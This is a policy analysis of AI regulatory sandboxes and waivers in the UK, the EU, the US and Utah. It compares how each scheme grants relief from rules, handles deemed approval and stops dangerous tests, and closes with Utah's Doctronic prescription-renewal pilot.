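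Some of the rules it might modify are out of date. The laws on what may use Britain's roads and pavements date partly from 1835, and DSIT says the lack of a specific framework for delivery robots is holding businesses back. The rules on medical radiation are a more delicate candidate. They require a registered professional to be responsible for each scan and its interpretation, so AI can assist a radiologist but cannot replace one. DSIT suggested a supervised pilot of AI that reads scans autonomously.

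DSIT also proposed "red lines", rules that the Lab could never modify. It intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But the rule in DSIT's own example, which requires a human to answer for each scan, is a safety provision, since the radiation rules exist to protect patients. Either the red line does not cover all safety provisions, or the Lab could not modify the rule in DSIT's example. When DSIT asked the public which rules should be off limits, its list of examples left out safety. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses published in July, promises to maintain "standards and protections" but does not name any law that would be off limits.

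The economic case for the Lab also relies on weak comparisons. DSIT expects participants to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, citing a 2023 OECD report. Cornelli and colleagues found a 15% increase, or 1.15 times. A simple comparison between sandbox firms and ordinary start-ups could produce a very large ratio even if the sandbox had no effect, because the FCA selects promising firms. DSIT also argues that sandboxes with power to modify statutes bring exceptional returns, citing a 40% cut in time to market from the FCA's innovation programme. But the FCA cannot waive statutes. If its programme achieved that result, it did so with advice, licensing and waivers of its own rules, which is an argument for trying those tools first.

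Some respondents doubted that regulation was the main obstacle. The Royal Statistical Society welcomed the Lab in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, but thought that missing skills and poorly prepared data held AI back more than regulation did. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, wanted the Lab to include legal protection for researchers who red-team high-risk models, which would extend the scheme beyond companies selling products.

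The government plans to make successful changes permanent, also through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually approve or reject but not amend. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government as saying that the bill creating the powers "is not about deregulation". But the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the same bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. That would put regulators under more pressure to see the pilots they supervise succeed. The government could then remove a rule nationwide after a short trial without accidents, even if the trial was too small to detect a rare but serious harm. Deciding before each pilot how many cases it needs, and what result would count as failure, would make that mistake less likely.

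So far the Lab only gives advice. The government launched it for legal services in June 2026, with help from four regulators, including those for solicitors and data protection, and applications opened on 3 August. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that legal requirements "will remain the same" and that taking part does not mean approval or endorsement. Power to change the law depends on the planned Regulating for Growth Bill. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (September 2026) promised that this power would be ready to use in 2027.

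## The EU's AI sandboxes and real-world tests

Britain has not yet passed the law that would let its AI Growth Lab suspend other laws. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox, but companies that join must still meet all the usual requirements. They get advice from the authorities, and protection from fines while they follow it. The Act also lets companies test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox, which is a bigger concession because those systems have not yet passed their conformity assessments.

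### One company's route through a sandbox

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon has written high-risk software that ranks job applicants, but doesn't know how much bias testing the AI Act requires. It could apply to Portugal's sandbox, alone or with an employer that wants to use the product. Under the current terms in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and small companies pay nothing beyond exceptional costs. The authority must answer within three months, but an application isn't automatically accepted if it fails to do so.

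Article 58 requires the European Commission to guarantee these terms in an implementing regulation, a more detailed law under the Act. Until the Commission adopts that regulation, the terms are less secure, and the Lisbon company probably cannot hold the Portuguese authority to the three-month limit.

Once the authority admits the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan that covers the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The company might first run its software on 5,000 old applications to see whether it ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and then try it on live vacancies at one employer. Since the European Union's amendments of July 2026, the sandbox plan also includes the plan for any real-world test. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise it.

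*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities, from guidance before the application to monitoring after the exit. In a "core" sandbox, the authority gives only legal guidance. In an "extended" one, technical experts also test the system for accuracy, bias and security. A company that already has good test results may need only the core sandbox.

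Article 57 sets out the authority's duties during the project; its original text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*. The authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the company's countermeasures work. If the software does rank women lower and the company cannot correct it, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and must tell the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Otherwise the project runs for the agreed period, which the authority may extend. The Act sets no maximum length.

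At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Officials and outside assessors must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. But the report creates no presumption of conformity, so they don't have to treat the product as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The Lisbon company may benefit less from the report than a maker of medical devices would, because providers of hiring software normally carry out their own conformity assessment. Without an outside assessor, the report will matter mainly if an authority investigates later.

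### What a sandbox relaxes

The main concession is protection from fines. If the company keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act. If the data protection authority actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance, it cannot fine the company under data protection law either. The wording covers only "prospective providers", so a company that already sells a system may not be protected when it tests a major change to it.

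People harmed by the experiment can still sue, and authorities can still order corrections. In these respects, the protection resembles the "no enforcement action" letters of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

Immunity from AI Act fines gives a company little protection while it is still developing its product, because most duties for high-risk systems begin only when the product goes on the market or into service. Before then, the company could still break the Act's prohibitions or its rules on real-world tests. But data protection law applies from the first day the company trains a model on personal data, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The company therefore has good reason to make sure that the data protection authority takes part.

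| Rule | What happens to it in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Unchanged |
| Fines under the AI Act | None, if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Fines under other laws | None, if the responsible authority took part and gave guidance |
| Compensation for people harmed | Unchanged |
| Official orders to correct or stop | Unchanged |
| Limits on reusing personal data | Looser for some systems in the public interest |
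| Six-month limit on real-world tests | The authority may lift it |

Researchers disagree about whether an authority can go further and suspend the requirements themselves. Ahern thinks it cannot. Buscemi and colleagues, who describe their reading of the Act as provisional, write that authorities may grant temporary derogations, for example from duties to keep documents or logs, if fundamental rights are not at risk.

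Ahern's reading fits the text better. Article 57 exempts companies from fines but does not let authorities suspend a requirement, and they must use their discretion "within the limits of the relevant law". The two readings would often lead to the same result, since a company that is only testing a product does not yet have to complete its documents. They differ if the company wants to start selling and finish the documents later, which Ahern's reading would not allow.

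The Act contains one clear derogation, in Article 76. When a real-world test takes place inside a sandbox, the authority may lift the usual time limit and the condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. A longer test makes sense for a product whose effects appear slowly, such as software that assigns pupils to courses. Lifting the protection for vulnerable people is much harder to justify, because close supervision of the company does not make a child or a disabled person less vulnerable.

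Some supporters of sandboxes do not want them to relax rules. Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, argues for permanent sandboxes that give companies better support in meeting existing rules. Hidalgo directs AI policy work at Adigital, a Spanish association of digital businesses, so this preference does not come only from regulators.

### Reusing personal data

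Data protection law generally stops organisations from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Inside a sandbox, Article 59 relaxes this rule for systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public services. For example, a hospital could use old scans to train a model that detects tumours. Hiring for private employers is not on the list, so the Lisbon company could not rely on Article 59 to use old job applications.

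The hospital must also show that it needs the scans to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. It must keep the scans in an isolated environment that only authorised staff can access, and delete them when it leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends. The processing may not lead to any decision about the patients, so if the model finds a tumour that doctors missed, Article 59 gives the hospital no basis for acting on the result.

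The model keeps what it learned from the scans after they are deleted. The hospital takes the trained model out of the sandbox, and some models can reproduce parts of their training data. The people whose data the hospital used would have to rely on the conformity assessment and ordinary data protection law for protection against this.

Everyone else in a sandbox needs a normal legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked the Commission to state this explicitly in the implementing regulation, because companies might otherwise assume that admission to a sandbox gives them a legal basis. It also wanted each sandbox plan to list the categories of personal data involved and the safeguards for them.

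### Tests outside a sandbox

Under Article 60, a company can test its product on real people outside a sandbox. It sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. In countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence, the company has to wait for an answer.

The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test. The company must report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it cannot contain the danger. It must also register the test in an EU database, but the public cannot see the entry unless the company agrees.

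Participants must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved.

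These conditions suit some products better than others. When the Lisbon company tests its software on live vacancies, applicants may consent because they fear that refusing will count against them, and such consent is hardly free. Article 60 also requires that the company be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. But if the software ranks a good candidate last and the employer hires someone else, correcting the ranking a month later does not get that candidate the job.

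The company could solve both problems by hiding the rankings from the recruiters until they had made their choice. Nobody would then lose a job because of the test, and applicants could refuse to take part without being disadvantaged. But the company would not learn how recruiters behave when they see a ranking, such as whether they stop reading the applications at the bottom. Tests whose effects can be reversed may therefore miss the behaviour most likely to cause harm after launch.

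Deemed approval is another weakness. It protects companies from delays, but a slow authority is probably overworked and might let a dangerous plan through because no one had time to read it. The company must still meet the other conditions, and officials can inspect the test without warning, but they are less likely to do so if they have not read the plan. A better rule would limit deemed approval to tests in which the system's output cannot affect anyone until the authority has replied.

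### From job applications to cars

Article 60 originally covered only AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The 2026 amendments extended it to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the new testing provisions to 2 August 2026. The EU's other rules on testing these products still apply, so a company testing a diagnostic system on patients may also need approval under medical law.

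For vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships, the amendments added a separate Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the authority have to agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Authorities must also remove practical obstacles, for instance in the procedures for getting access to public roads.

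Article 60a carries over most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit, but not the requirement that the system's decisions can be reversed. The omission makes sense because no one can undo a car's decision to brake too late, but it means that a framework has to prevent harm beforehand. The amendments require "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, and leave the member states to work out what that means in specific situations, such as when a car approaches a pedestrian crossing.

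The consent requirement does little to protect pedestrians during a road test. The Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which clearly covers a passenger who signed a form. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the car is probably not participating, so the company would not need that person's consent, even though the pedestrian may be in more danger than the passenger.

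It is also unclear how Article 60a fits with existing safety law. Tests must comply with the rules for the product concerned, such as those for approving vehicles, but those rules must not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A company could argue that this lifts any vehicle rule that blocks its test, while an authority could argue that it lifts only rules that would make every test impossible. This will have to be settled in the national frameworks, possibly in different ways.

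### Late sandboxes and an unfinished rulebook

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, the same day the requirements for hiring software were due to take effect. The amendments moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the postponed requirements begin. A company that applied to a sandbox opening on that date and waited three months for an answer would have about a month left before the requirements applied. The new timetable is better, but it still mainly helps companies in countries that open their sandboxes early.

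The amendments also allow the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. It would cover systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the system and the model. It would also cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for systems for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts, and for systems provided by police forces, border authorities and banks.

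Small companies would have priority in this sandbox, but few of them could enter it. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model, as most do, would have to apply to a national sandbox. Only the large AI developers and platforms clearly qualify. According to the law firm CMS, the original plan was for the AI Office to open the sandbox in 2028. The final text gives no date and does not require the Office to open one.

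The Commission does not appear to have adopted the implementing regulation by early December 2026. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and sent a version to the EDPS in February 2026. The July amendments then required the regulation to also cover the governance of sandboxes and the role of data protection authorities, so the Commission may have had to revise the draft.

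The February draft, as the EDPS describes it, would let authorities favour some sectors each year, for example those of strategic importance or those where companies find the Act hardest to apply. Authorities would also judge whether a project was economically viable. The EDPS objected that the AI Act contains no such criterion and that officials may find it impossible to assess. The criterion could also exclude useful projects that are not meant to make money, such as a charity's system for checking benefit decisions.

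It is also unclear whether an authority can publish an exit report without the company's consent. Article 57 allows publication only if both agree, but the draft has a second provision on publishing a report or its key findings, and the EDPS asked whether authorities could use it when the company refuses. If they can, other companies will learn more from each project, but some potential applicants will stay away to protect their trade secrets.

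All this makes it hard for a company to plan. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes the law less stable. Learning from experience is a reasonable aim for a law about fast-changing technology, but the EU moved both the sandbox deadline and the high-risk requirements before it had much experience to learn from.

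### Spain's pilot

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox in collaboration with the Commission and closed it on 12 June 2026. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports 44 applications and 11 systems that completed the programme. Spain had selected 12 systems to take part.

Participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked whether the systems complied with the Act. The programme also produced technical guides to the high-risk requirements, which Spain's AI supervisory agency has published. The guides may be the most valuable result, because the companies that Spain turned away can use them too.

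The pilot tested whether officials could teach companies what the law would later require. The requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so officials had none to relax, and the pilot could not show whether relaxing rules is safe or useful.

The ministry's announcement contains little evidence even on that question. It gives no figures for how many faults the companies found or corrected, what compliance cost them, or how their systems performed before and after. It also doesn't compare them with the 32 applicants that were not selected. A company that finishes the programme has shown persistence, and perhaps received good advice, but it could still sell a biased product.

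Spain's agency could still learn more by asking both groups in 2028 how long they took to reach the market, how much they spent on compliance, and how many complaints or official corrections followed. Applicants that narrowly missed a place would make the fairest comparison, as with Britain's financial sandbox. With only 11 systems, even a large difference might be due to chance, but other countries could collect the same figures so that the results could be combined.

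Spain is preparing further rounds. A bill its government approved in May 2026 would allow more sandboxes in individual sectors and require authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part in all of them.

### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, studied the member states' preparations up to June 2025 and identified three problems. The first is the authorities' capacity to cover so many fields. A financial regulator that runs a sandbox already knows finance, but an AI authority may have to advise on both hiring software and exam marking, and assess effects on fundamental rights as well as physical safety. The same state also has to act as guide, promoter of innovation, supervisor and enforcer.

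By Ahern's count, 19 of the 27 member states had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024. The other eight may have lacked money or expertise, but they must still open an AI sandbox. If every member state ran a programme the size of Spain's, which had places for 12 systems, the EU would have places for 324. Ahern points out that general advice centres can help far more small companies than sandboxes can, and often sooner.

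The second problem is coordination. National authorities could interpret the same requirement differently, and companies could then choose the most lenient sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". Marcelin shares this concern and attributes it partly to some authorities having more staff and money than others. Officials in a poorly staffed sandbox may be lenient unintentionally because they miss problems.

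Article 58 makes this choice more valuable, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If the Lisbon company found the Portuguese authority too strict, it could apply in another country and sell its product in Portugal afterwards. The Portuguese authority would have to take a favourable exit report into account but would not be bound by it. The immunity from fines would probably hold in Portugal too. No one has yet shown that companies choose sandboxes this way, and with so few in operation there has been little opportunity.

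Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to issue rules and guidance that keep national sandboxes consistent. She does not want a single central sandbox. The implementing regulation is the obvious place for these rules and guidance, which makes its delay more serious. It could require authorities to share their interpretations with each other before giving them to a company, so that other countries would at least see a lenient answer.

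The third problem is that companies may not want to take part. They would have to reveal confidential information to the authority that may later investigate them, and they would get neither relief from the requirements nor a presumption of conformity. Companies can obtain that presumption by following harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. Following the standards may be quicker for a company with good engineers and lawyers.

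For now, this comparison favours the sandboxes more than Ahern suggests, because the standards are late. The EU gave the delay as one of its reasons for amending the Act. A company that needs to know today how much bias testing is enough can get an answer from a sandbox, while the relevant standard does not exist yet. Once the standards arrive, sandboxes will be useful mainly for products that the standards do not fit.

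Solving the third problem could make the second one worse. If an exit report carried a presumption of conformity, more companies would apply, but a lenient authority could then give a product an advantage in all 27 countries. The EU should therefore not strengthen the exit report until it has a way to check that national sandboxes use the same tests.

People outside companies could also apply. Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes compared 16 sandboxes relevant to AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026). They observe that generative AI lets people outside conventional firms build and deploy systems, and that little is known about whether sandboxes are accessible to them. A volunteer group has even less legal expertise than a start-up, so it may have more to gain from free advice.

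### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council accepts temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements inside a sandbox. Ahern finds that the AI Act lacks the power to grant such exemptions.

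Under the recommendation, member states should set clear conditions for liability, confidential information, intellectual property and how a product reaches the market after the test. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. That guidance would fill a gap left by Spain's pilot and the studies of financial sandboxes if it led countries to record harm as well as investment and participation.

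The recommendation does not settle the dispute about AI sandboxes, though. Divissenko describes the Commission's proposal of September 2026, on which the recommendation is based, as non-binding. The Commission explained that the proposal was meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. In any case, a recommendation cannot override a regulation such as the AI Act. A member state could use a national sandbox to waive its own traffic law and let a delivery robot onto the pavement, but could not excuse the robot's maker from any duty under the AI Act.

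## Waivers that suspend a rule for one company in the United States

A company in an EU sandbox must still obey the AI Act, even when no authority can fine it for a mistake. An American waiver, by contrast, can suspend a rule for one company. For example, a regulation might require banks to have an employee check every loan refusal. The regulator could issue guidance on what counts as a check. If it exempted a bank from fines, the duty would remain, and it could still order the bank to review its past refusals. With a waiver, the bank would not have to check refusals at all, though its competitors still would.

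The distinction is less clear in practice, because American waivers are often promises by officials not to enforce the rule against the holder, similar to the "no enforcement action" letters of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. But a waiver under the main federal bill could last ten years, and a White House office could grant it over the regulator's objection.

### Applying under the SANDBOX Act

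Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750) on 10 September 2025. Under the bill, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run a programme in which companies could test or sell AI products without complying with certain federal rules. The bill describes these trials as limited but sets no maximum number of customers.

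A company could ask for a waiver of almost any federal regulation or piece of guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write. OSTP could not waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*), which limits what some businesses could gain. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce wants the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. But a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give reasons, so a waiver could free a lender from the regulation's detailed requirements but not from the duty to explain. A waiver could do more for self-driving vehicles, since many transport regulations assume a human operator.

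The company has to name each rule it wants waived and explain why the product's benefits outweigh its risks. Benefits are defined broadly enough to include creating jobs and making the company's own business more efficient. The company must describe every reasonably foreseeable risk, but the agency weighs the benefits against only health and safety risks, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. A health and safety risk has to be "likely" to cause harm, so a small chance of a disaster may not qualify. Economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which would not normally include a wrongly refused mortgage.

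OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agency that administers the rule, and the agency then has 90 days to decide. If several agencies administer the rules, each decides separately. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why neither partial approval nor changes would solve the problem. If changes would solve it, the agency can recommend them, and the company has 60 days to revise its application. Approving requires less explanation and not responding requires none, so refusing takes an overworked agency the most work.

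### An application that gets no answer

Suppose a company asks to waive one rule. The agency obtains the single 30-day extension that the bill allows, but still does not decide.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | OSTP receives the completed application |
| 14 | OSTP sends it to the agency, on the last permitted day |
| 104 | The agency's 90 days end, but it has obtained 30 more |
| 134 | The extension ends without a decision; OSTP must presume that the agency does not object, and grants the waiver |
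| 179 | On the last permitted day, OSTP gives the company a written agreement; once everyone has signed, the waiver takes effect |
| About 909 | The first two-year term ends |

Without the extension, each step after day 104 would come 30 days earlier.

This is a weak form of deemed approval, because OSTP may proceed with the application but does not have to. The agency head is also supposed to be a party to the written agreement, and the bill does not settle what happens if an agency head who missed the deadline refuses to sign. The company would argue that the agency had lost its right to refuse, and the agency would reply that failing to object is different from agreeing to a contract.

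The bill has a more serious flaw when an agency never answers. The written agreement must contain terms that reduce the risks listed in the agency's decision, and the company's public warning to consumers draws on the same list. Without a decision, there is no list. Read literally, the bill would then let a company sign an agreement with no safety terms, even though its product had received the least scrutiny. OSTP could add terms anyway, but it would first have to do the technical work that the agency had not done.

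Without a deadline, an agency could defeat a start-up's application by waiting until the company ran out of money, and would never have to give reasons that a court could review. The bill could keep the deadline and require OSTP to write the missing risk assessment before granting a waiver.

### When the agency refuses

A company whose application fails could appeal to OSTP, whose director, Michael Kratsios, would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. If he decided it did, he would approve the application and publish only a statement of how the company had dealt with those concerns. The agency could not appeal his decision within the programme.

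The director can also apply for a waiver himself if he believes it would advance AI in the United States. The agency reviews his application in the usual way, but Kraus notes that if the agency refuses, the director can appeal and then rule on his own appeal. Once he has granted such a waiver, any company may apply to use it. A procedure for exempting one company could therefore exempt most of an industry, although each company would still have to sign its own agreement.

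Courts might provide a check, since the bill lists several decisions that people can challenge as final, including an agency's recorded decision, a renewal and a revocation. The list does not clearly cover a waiver that OSTP grants on appeal or after an agency fails to respond. An opponent could still argue that general administrative law allows a challenge, but the bill should explicitly allow one, because the expert agency did not support these waivers.

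### Incidents, renewals and repeal

While the waiver lasts, no agency may fine or prosecute the company for breaking the waived rule, as long as the company keeps to its agreement. The company must report to OSTP three times during the waiver's first term: soon after the start, just after the halfway point and shortly before the end. It must also tell OSTP and the agency within 72 hours about any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. The 72 hours run from the incident, which makes little sense for harm that takes time to appear, because a company that learns in June that its software missed a tumour in May has already broken the reporting rule.

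OSTP must renew the waiver on request, up to four times, unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement. The company does not have to show that the product has been safe, and the agency has no vote on renewal. With five two-year terms, a waiver can last ten years, which is a long time to test a technology that changes every few months.

The bill is weakest on how to stop a test. OSTP may revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement, and must first give the company at least 30 days to correct the problem. If a company follows every term and its product turns out to be dangerous, the bill provides no power to suspend the waiver. Other laws would still apply, and OSTP and the agency could write a suspension power into the agreement, but the company would have to accept it.

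The programme ends 12 years after OSTP sets it up, but it could change permanent rules before then. Each year OSTP must send Congress a "special message" recommending which regulations to repeal or amend because companies have operated safely without them. According to Kraus, Congress could adopt these recommendations by simple majorities, without risking a Senate filibuster. The message must explain why Congress should repeal or amend every rule that OSTP has waived. Oddly, it must do the same for every rule that an agency refused to waive, even if the agency defended the rule successfully.

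OSTP must also give Congress an annual report that names the holders of waivers and describes any harm to the public. That is more than most sandboxes publish, but neither document has to compare the holders with companies that followed the rule. As with Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab, a few years without an accident could make a rule against rare accidents look unnecessary. Kraus makes the related criticism that the bill does nothing to encourage amending a rule rather than abolishing it. He suggests that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

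The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's committee the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act* page showed no further action by June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current session ends in January 2027, the bill lapses and Cruz would have to reintroduce it.

### A version for banks

A cryptocurrency bill includes a similar scheme for the financial industry. Section 10509 of the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, or CLARITY Act, in a version before the U.S. Senate, would require six regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to set up "AI Innovation Labs". Each lab would be an office that handles requests from banks and other regulated firms to depart from a regulation. Lawmakers from both parties had already reintroduced a separate bill for such labs in 2025, FedScoop reported.

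An applicant must propose an "alternative compliance strategy", naming the regulation and describing another way to comply. The bank from the earlier example might offer to have employees review a random sample of loan refusals each month instead of checking every one. If the firm shows that it more likely than not meets the criteria, the regulator must approve the project and can then enforce the regulation only through the alternative strategy. The regulator keeps its powers against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices. Section 10509 is better designed than the SANDBOX Act in that the firm must put something in place of the rule.

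Its version of deemed approval is much stronger, however. The regulator has 120 days to decide and can extend that by another 120. If it still has not decided, the application is "deemed approved and effective", with no agreement left to sign. The project would presumably run under whatever limits on size and growth the firm had proposed.

An approved project would run for at least a year, and the section sets no maximum. The regulator would have to ask a court for an injunction to halt a project that had become dangerous. Regulators would report the results to Congress each year but could not name the firms. The section does not require firms to tell customers that they are part of a test, so someone denied a loan because of an experimental model might not know they had anything to complain about.

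The bill's drafters did limit another sandbox, which Section 10501 would create for innovative products under the securities and commodities regulators. It would admit only firms with no more than 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, cap customer money at $20 million, and let each regulator approve up to 20 projects a year. Section 10509 has none of these limits, so even the largest bank in the country could apply.

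In July 2026, 78 organisations, including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the labs (Americans for Financial Reform, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill*, 2026). They argue that financial firms already use AI within existing law, and that waivers would expose customers to discriminatory lending, abusive debt collection and wrongly frozen accounts while the firms kept the profits.

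The letter overstates its case in places. It warns of "full waivers" of civil rights and consumer protection laws, but a lab could waive only regulations, so the statutes behind them would still apply. It also predicts that injured people would have almost no way to get redress, but section 10509 restricts what regulators can enforce and does not mention private lawsuits. Still, the SANDBOX Act expressly protects consumers' existing rights to sue, and section 10509 could easily include the same protection.

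Nam (2026), in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, reported that the CLARITY Act suffered a defeat in the Senate on 15 September 2026. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) described the bill as still awaiting further action after senators voted 50 to 49 against taking it up. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

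### How Utah grants relief

Utah already has a working programme. A 2024 law created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened that July, according to Government Technology. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company and the state agency whose rules apply. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that mitigation can include terms on civil fines, restitution to users, and "cure periods", which give a company time to correct a violation before the state punishes it. An agreement can also suspend a rule. Texas also has a sandbox, where an approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months.

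Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, differs from the two federal proposals mainly in how a waiver starts and stops.

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs | Utah's Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Signed in October 2025 |
| Who grants the waiver | The agency, or OSTP on appeal | The financial regulator | The AI office and the licensing agency together |
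| If the agency does not answer | OSTP may proceed | Automatic approval after 240 days | No waiver, because every party must sign |
| Longest term | Ten years | No maximum | One year, plus one extension of up to a year |
| Stopping a dangerous project that keeps to its terms | No stated power | A court can order it | The state can end it at any time |

### ElizaChat and the boundary of therapy

One of Utah's earlier agreements is with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. States license therapists, and a chatbot cannot hold a licence. The company cannot predict how each conversation will develop. An app that suggests breathing exercises before an exam is probably safe from prosecution, but one that discusses a student's panic attacks every evening might be practising therapy.

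A cure period suits this kind of uncertainty. If the app started providing therapy, the company could correct it before the state imposed a penalty. This is milder relief than a waiver because the licensing rule stays in force. But it protects the company better than the student, because a correction made 30 days after a chatbot responds badly to a suicidal teenager helps only later users.

A low number of complaints would also be weak evidence that such an app is safe. Teenagers may not want adults to know they used it, and those it harms most may be the least likely to complain. A useful trial would check how often the app recognised a crisis and passed the student to a counsellor, and would have clinicians review a sample of the conversations it did not pass on.

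### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic's agreement affects people who regularly take medicine for conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. When a prescription runs out, a patient can ask the company's AI to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system confirms the prescription, asks about side effects and allergies, and checks for interactions with other medicines, then renews it or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

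Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI do so. Although it is titled a draft, the office, the company and the state's licensing division have all signed it. The division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as practising without a licence, and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the clinician did not deal with the patient directly. The agreement also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

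All other laws still apply, including privacy law, and injured patients can still sue. Before the AI handles a request, patients must be told that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Doctronic sends the office a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and a random sample of cases. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which also ends the company's protection.

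The agreement also includes terms meant to prevent the risk-washing that critics see in financial sandboxes. Utah disclaims any endorsement of the product, and Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its advertising without permission. But the state itself publicized the agreement in a press release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

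The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The waiver matters more in the later phases, because in the first phase a licensed person still makes the final decision.

### What the pilot has found

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch. The pilot was still in its first phase, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis of cases where the AI and a doctor disagreed rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. An outside red team found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made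 harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

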